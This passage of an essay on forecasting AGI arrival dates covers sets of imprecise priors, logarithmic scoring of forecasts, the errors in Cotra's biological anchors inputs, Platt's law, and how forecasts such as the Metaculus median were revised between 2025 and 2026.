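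### Using a set of priors

Every method so far ends with a single distribution. Some people think the evidence about AGI doesn't justify one, and that a forecaster should instead hold a set of priors containing every distribution the evidence doesn't rule out. An event then has a *lower probability*, the smallest that any member of the set gives it, and an *upper probability*, the largest. The range between them is called an *imprecise probability*. Someone who refuses to choose between the two forecasters in the table would say AGI has a 5% to 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

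A common way to build a set is to start with a favoured prior, p₀, and mix in a little of any other prior, q. With a weight of 10%, the set contains every distribution of the form

p = 0.9 × p₀ + 0.1 × q.

An event's probability is lowest when q gives it no chance and highest when q makes it certain. If p₀ is Ord's distribution, the results are:

| Transformative AI arrives | Favoured prior | Lower probability | Upper probability |
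|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| Within 5 years | 20% | 18% | 28% |
| By 2038 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Within 100 years | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Each range is ten percentage points wide, but for an unlikely event nearly all of it lies above the favoured figure. The median also becomes a range, from the date at which the favoured prior reaches 44% to the date at which it reaches 56%. If Ord's hazard rate is constant between his published points, that is roughly 2036 to 2044. The arithmetic is the same as for a catch-all hypothesis whose contents are unknown, but someone with imprecise beliefs reports the range without choosing a q.

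### Why precision might fall for unprecedented events

In an online debate about such forecasts, one participant argued that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that formed it. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, while people who forecast AGI have had almost no feedback on the event itself. AGI is also unusually complicated, so there is little reason to think forecasters can distinguish 50% from 45% by intuition. On this view, the range of probabilities should widen gradually as an event gets less like anything forecasters have practised on. The participant stressed that an imprecise forecaster can still judge some outcomes more likely than others.

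A critic replied that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented events. The first participant answered that this shows, at most, that people can be somewhat precise in some fields, and that it is unclear how far the result extends to AGI. Another critic saw no positive reason to complicate Bayesian reasoning. The defender challenged this critic to give a probability that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence from Earth will have values close to those of people alive today, and to explain why that number is the only correct one.

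The challenge to state a precise prior is a good one, but failing it doesn't prove that no single prior would be adequate. As a third person noted, people may fail because no precise prior fits what they know, because they have one and don't use it, or because they can only work it out approximately. Any of these reasons would justify reporting a range, but only the first means that more careful thought would never narrow the range to a single number.

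The survey results are some of the best evidence for imprecision. People who had one definite distribution in mind shouldn't give dates 56 years apart for two closely related events. However, most of that gap might disappear if respondents saw both questions together and thought about how they were connected, which would make it an ordinary mistake. A range also needs exact endpoints, and anyone who can't justify 50% over 48% will have just as much trouble justifying a range that starts at 45%.

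### Sets too wide to learn

If a set contains every possible prior, no evidence can change the range of probabilities. Suppose five test results each have a 60% probability if AGI is coming early and 20% if it is coming late. Together they favour early arrival by 243 to 1, which raises a prior of 50% to 99.6%. But the set also contains priors of one in a billion and lower, so the range is 0% to 100% both before and after the tests.

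Even a weight of only 10% on other priors can fail in a similar way. Suppose the favoured prior gives early and late arrival equal probability, so the set's range for early arrival is 45% to 55%. If q can only divide its probability between those two hypotheses, the five results narrow the range to between 99.5% and 99.7%. But if q can be any prior, it can put all its probability on the hypothesis that AGI is late and that these five results were certain to occur. The range then becomes 26% to 99.9%. Strong evidence for early arrival has lowered the bottom of the range from 45% to 26%, because the set includes a hypothesis designed to fit the results.

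A forecaster can prevent this by deciding in advance which priors are reasonable. For example, the four waiting-time rules, from the scale-invariant rule to a first-trial probability of 1/1000, give AGI between a 0.9% and a 12.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If recent progress is 110 times as probable when AGI arrives by then as when it arrives later, the range becomes 51% to 94%. The evidence does change the forecast, since every prior in the set now makes arrival by the end of 2036 more likely than not. The range is wider in percentage points, but the odds at the top are still about 15 times the odds at the bottom, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number. More evidence will narrow the range only by pushing both ends towards 0% or 100%.

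### Decisions that need a further rule

A forecaster with a single prior can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a set of priors, an option may be better under some and worse under others, so the forecaster needs another rule for choosing.

Suppose one ticket pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2038, another pays $100 if it doesn't, and each costs $48. If a forecaster's probability of arrival by 2038 ranges from 45% to 55%, the expected profit on either ticket ranges from −$3 to $7. A cautious rule, which chooses the option with the best worst-case expected profit, rejects each ticket when it is offered alone. But the two together cost $96 and always pay $100. A more permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better under every prior. It allows buying both tickets, but if they are offered separately, it also allows rejecting both and missing a certain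 $4 profit. Defenders of imprecision can answer that the forecaster should consider the tickets together, because buying both beats buying neither under every prior. But real decisions often arrive one at a time, and a forecaster with a precise probability of 50% would buy each ticket even when considering it alone.

The further rule matters only for close decisions. Ord reasons that a project that pays off in five years keeps about 80% of its value, because there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first. Across the set of priors in the table, the share kept ranges from 72% to 82%. If the project would otherwise be worth twice as much as the best short-term alternative, it wins under every prior in the set. If it would be worth only 1.3 times as much, the result ranges from 6% worse than the alternative to 7% better. A forecaster who treats Ord's 20% as exact would choose the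 project by a margin of 4%, even though raising the chance to only 24% would reverse the choice.

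## What past AGI forecasts show about spread

People have published dates for AGI for decades, but nobody can yet tell whether most of them are right, because many are still in the future and people dispute whether existing systems already count as AGI. The record is still useful because a distribution also gives a probability to each year passing without AGI, and because several forecasts relied on quantities that researchers have since measured.

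### Scoring a distribution on one event

The *logarithmic score* is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores zero, and each halving of the probability costs one bit. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Another gives 8%, roughly the chance that Cotra's biological anchors model gave to transformative AI becoming affordable by then. If AGI arrives in time, the first forecaster wins by

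log₂(0.25/0.08) = 1.6 bits.

If it doesn't, the second forecaster scores higher by log₂(0.92/0.75), or 0.3 bits. A lead of 1.6 bits is modest, even though most people would simply call the first forecaster right. It multiplies the odds in the first forecaster's favor by about three, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give the first about 76% of the weight.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 25% expects to lose about 0.2 bits by reporting either 8% or 50% instead. The score also depends on spread. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 10 years and another over the next 50. The first scores 2.3 bits better if AGI arrives in the first decade, but takes an infinite loss if it arrives in the eleventh year, because they gave that year zero probability.

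Very low probabilities carry a similar risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters forecast several inputs to Cotra's model. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their forecasts of those inputs imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave it 3.75%. A forecast of 3.75% would score 3.2 bits worse than one of 35% if transformative AI arrives by 2070, and 0.6 bits better if it doesn't.

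### Scores that come before AGI

AGI's arrival will give each forecaster only one score, probably too late to be of much use. Intermediate events come sooner, and their scores add up. Suppose five unrelated events all happened, and one of our two forecasters had given each event a 25% chance while the other had given it 8%. Their total scores would differ by 8.2 bits, which is equivalent to odds of about 300 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster.

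Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast scored one bit better. Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) says a group of superforecasters had given 1%, which would put them four bits behind him. A commenter replied that the report on their tournament implies at least 5%, which would reduce the gap to 1.7 bits or less.

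Measured quantities can also show which part of a model failed. They are less informative about the arrival date if nobody knows how they relate to AGI, but forecasters can't ignore them if their model depends on them.

### Where biological anchors went wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but that her median arrival date, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible. The table compares three of her inputs with the superforecasters' answers and later estimates.

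| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Operations per dollar, around 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 6 to 8 months |

Cotra's spending forecast was somewhat high, if Epoch AI's $400 million estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a fair comparison. The superforecasters' figure was far too low. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* notes that GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million in 2022, so the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was out of date almost at once. Using their inputs in Cotra's model would have moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090.

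Computation also became cheaper than either forecast implied. The 15-fold gap between Cotra's figure and the later estimate probably exaggerates her error, because the later estimate extrapolates from the best chips on the market. Alexander thinks she was close on how fast prices would fall.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each operation about 30% more productive every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Together with growth in computation, this made the resources behind the largest models grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which Cotra had left out.

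Cotra based her figure on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She also warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main input to the model. Using 16 months unchanged would have removed only about 30% of the error in the growth rate. Alexander attributes the rest to the benchmark, a simple task on which researchers had already found the easiest improvements.

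Nobody has settled the correct halving time, even in hindsight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 8, 6 and 7½ months, while *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far faster rate when developers are matching a capability that already exists. All of these estimates imply that Cotra erred in the same direction.

Corrected growth rates only partly explain forecasts near 2030. Alexander cites a recalculation of Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's, that gives 2030 with updated numbers. *Takeoff speeds update* does such a recalculation in two steps. First, using Epoch AI's measurements of hardware and algorithms moves the date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Second, cutting the computation needed for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² moves it to about 2030. The cut is based on a guess that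 AI systems in late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

The growth rates are measured, though imperfectly, but the requirement is still a judgement. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* could move Cotra's median to about 2030 by changing only the requirement. If AGI arrives in 2030, the date alone won't show which input was wrong.

### Errors inside and outside the stated ranges

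Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2031 and a 17% chance by 2036, so arrival in 2036 would fall inside its 80% interval. Arrival by 2030 would fall outside it, but events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

The error in algorithmic progress is harder to excuse. The model used a single halving time for each anchor, and the shortest was two years, so no run could have produced a halving time of eight months. It also capped total improvement. For some anchors the cap was a factor of 100, which progress at 200% a year would reach in just over four years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had called the model overconfident because it treated core variables as fixed values.

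A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how using a range of growth rates would have widened the forecast. Alexander describes the model's distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve tenfold increases. At a steady 3.6-fold growth a year from 2020, AGI arrives in 2042. If the forecaster instead gives equal odds to annual growth of 2-fold, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, the arrival dates are 2060, 2042 and 2032. The median is still 2042, but the chance of arrival in 2032 is now one-third rather than zero.

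Small errors can also compound. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* points out that if five numbers in a product are each off by about a factor of two, the result is off by a factor of four to five if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but by a factor of 32 if they all point the same way. Alexander found that most of Cotra's smaller errors pointed the same way as the large one.

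According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra also thought a reasonable view could put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2090, and the probability by 2036 anywhere from 2% to 45%. A commenter warned against treating these ranges as formal confidence intervals, but they were still much wider than the range she allowed for algorithmic progress.

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He could sympathise with someone who said 40–50%, but not easily with anyone above 50%. Later, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. His original distribution was wide, but judged by his later view, the range of forecasts he had considered reasonable was too narrow. Transformative AI in his sense had not arrived, so this only compares his earlier opinion with his later one. Another commenter in the same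 discussion still thought a median of around 2045 was right for AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

### Medians exaggerate the gap between forecasters

In his post, Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of holding bad timelines and letting them control its funding. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* concludes that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. This looks obvious if one compares the medians. Yudkowsky never published a distribution, but commenters inferred a median between 2028 and 2030 from a half-serious bet and a remark about children reaching kindergarten. Cotra's median was more than twenty years later.

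A defender of Cotra compared probabilities instead. Her forecast implied perhaps a 10% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2036, while people with much shorter timelines might have said 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, they would beat her by two bits. A test at the end of 2030 is slightly less favorable to Cotra. If Yudkowsky's implied chance of AGI by then was 50% and hers was 8%, he would win by 2.6 bits if it arrives and lose by 0.9 bits if it doesn't.

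The defender is right that a gap of two decades between medians is a poor measure of who did better. But a difference of two bits still matters, since it shifts even odds to four to one. The comparison also depends on numbers that Yudkowsky never stated. He says his real answer to Cotra was that nobody knew, and that he called her dates too late only because people pressed him for a direction. Someone would have to turn "I don't know" into probabilities before it could be scored.

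He also rejects a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence, because he thinks the later median guided what Open Philanthropy did. Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance was plenty to justify urgent work, and that he had spent a lot of time planning for AGI within three, five or ten years. Their dispute is about decisions, so it can't be settled by the score, which only measures forecasts.

Critics also disagree over whether Yudkowsky was right for the right reasons. He expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander sees no such shift by 2026 but credits Yudkowsky's broader argument that AGI would come early if existing methods improved quickly or someone found new ones. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* counts test-time compute, which lets a model use more computation on each answer, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

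### Platt's law

If Platt was right that AGI always seems thirty years away, the forecast dates should get one year later every year. The table includes early forecasts from *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Cotra's median, and AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 years |
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 years |
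| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Just under 30 years |
| AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 years |
| AI researchers | 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

The predicted waits average about 31 years, which may be why the law sounds right, but they range from 18 to 45 years. The surveyed researchers shortened their predicted wait by 27 years over just eight years. Legg still gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, so his predicted date has stayed roughly the same while the wait has shrunk, though his threshold for AGI may have changed.

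In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger collection of 95 dated predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted a wait of 15 to 25 years. Expert predictions also contradicted one another considerably and looked much like past predictions that had failed. This supports the suspicion that people favour dates a comfortable distance away, but not that the distance is fixed at thirty years.

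A median that stays the same number of years away isn't always a sign of bad reasoning either. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant hazard rate of 2.3% a year will always have a median thirty years away until it arrives. The median date moves later only because each year without AGI rules out the earliest remaining dates.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable on average

In the opening example, the forecasts after a pass and after a failure averaged out to the original 31%, once weighted by how likely each result was. The same holds for any evidence:

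P(h) = Σ P(e) × P(h|e).

The sum runs over every possible result *e*.

The rule limits only the average change, so a coherent forecaster can be nearly certain that the next revision will be towards a later date. For the forecaster with a constant hazard and a median at the end of 2056, there is a 97.7% chance that 2027 passes without AGI, which would lower the probability of arrival by the end of 2056 from 50% to 48.8%. There is a 2.3% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would raise that probability to 100%. The average is still 50% because the rise, though unlikely, is much larger than the fall.

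The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance, and *r* is the probability that they will later raise it to 50%. When they do, the event should happen half the time, so *r* × 50% can't exceed 10%, and *r* is at most 20%. A coherent forecaster who starts at about 10% should therefore make a move like Karnofsky's, to above 50%, at most one time in five. One such revision is unremarkable, but frequent revisions of this size would show that the starting probabilities were too low.

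### The fall in the Metaculus median

In Forethought's graph, the Metaculus forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Five years of that 45-year drop came from time passing, so the forecast arrival date moved about 40 years earlier.

The original spread determines how surprising this should have been. With a median of 50 years and a constant hazard, the chance of AGI within ten years is 13%. Five years later, the forecast put that chance at 50%. By the same limit, a coherent forecaster could have given a revision that large at most a 26% chance. If the forecaster had the same median but gave AGI only a 2% chance in the first ten years, the limit would be 4%. The fall is therefore mild evidence against a broad distribution centred fifty years ahead, and much stronger evidence against a narrow one.

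Forecasters can revise in the same direction many times without having been slow to learn. The earlier observer, for example, gave even odds to the coin having a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. If the coin really favours heads, most tosses will raise their probability of heads, although they couldn't have predicted that trend at the start. The Metaculus graph also combines forecasts from a changing group of users, so it doesn't show any one person's revisions.

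The run of revisions becomes suspicious if the same kind of surprise keeps causing them. A forecaster who expected 3.6-fold growth and saw 10.7-fold growth could reasonably be surprised once or twice. After that, the forecast should include faster growth, and another year of it should change the forecast little. A good test would check whether each revision made the direction of the next one easier to predict. The overall fall doesn't show this, and anyone who extrapolated it would also have to explain why the forecast date should eventually move into the past.

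### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecasts have changed direction since 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that helped produce the timelines in *AI 2027*, reports that over that year Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder moved later, to 2029, and Lifland's to about 2032. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin describes preparing an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, only for opinion to reverse as he finished it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that useful AI agents would take another decade, but two months later he called them a powerful alien tool.

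Opinion moved more than the underlying trend. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 and continued to do so. If forecasters move their dates later and then back again without much change in the evidence, they are probably overreacting to individual products. That calls for smaller revisions, whereas a run of revisions in one direction might suggest slow learning and call for larger ones.

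By late 2026, most updated forecasts were earlier than they had been a year before. The Metaculus median was more than two years earlier, and at least one AI Futures Project forecaster predicted an earlier date than Kokotajlo had when *AI 2027* came out.

Some forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra found her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative with ten months of the year left. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a researcher who found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 more capable than expected, and then Opus 4.6 too. Repeated misses are a reason to move the next forecast of coding ability earlier, but they are weaker evidence about the remaining steps to AGI.

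Over the same period, progress was faster than Cotra had forecast but slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario's intermediate predictions in mid-2026 and found progress running at roughly 70–90% of its pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought 60% was also possible, which would mean early 2028.
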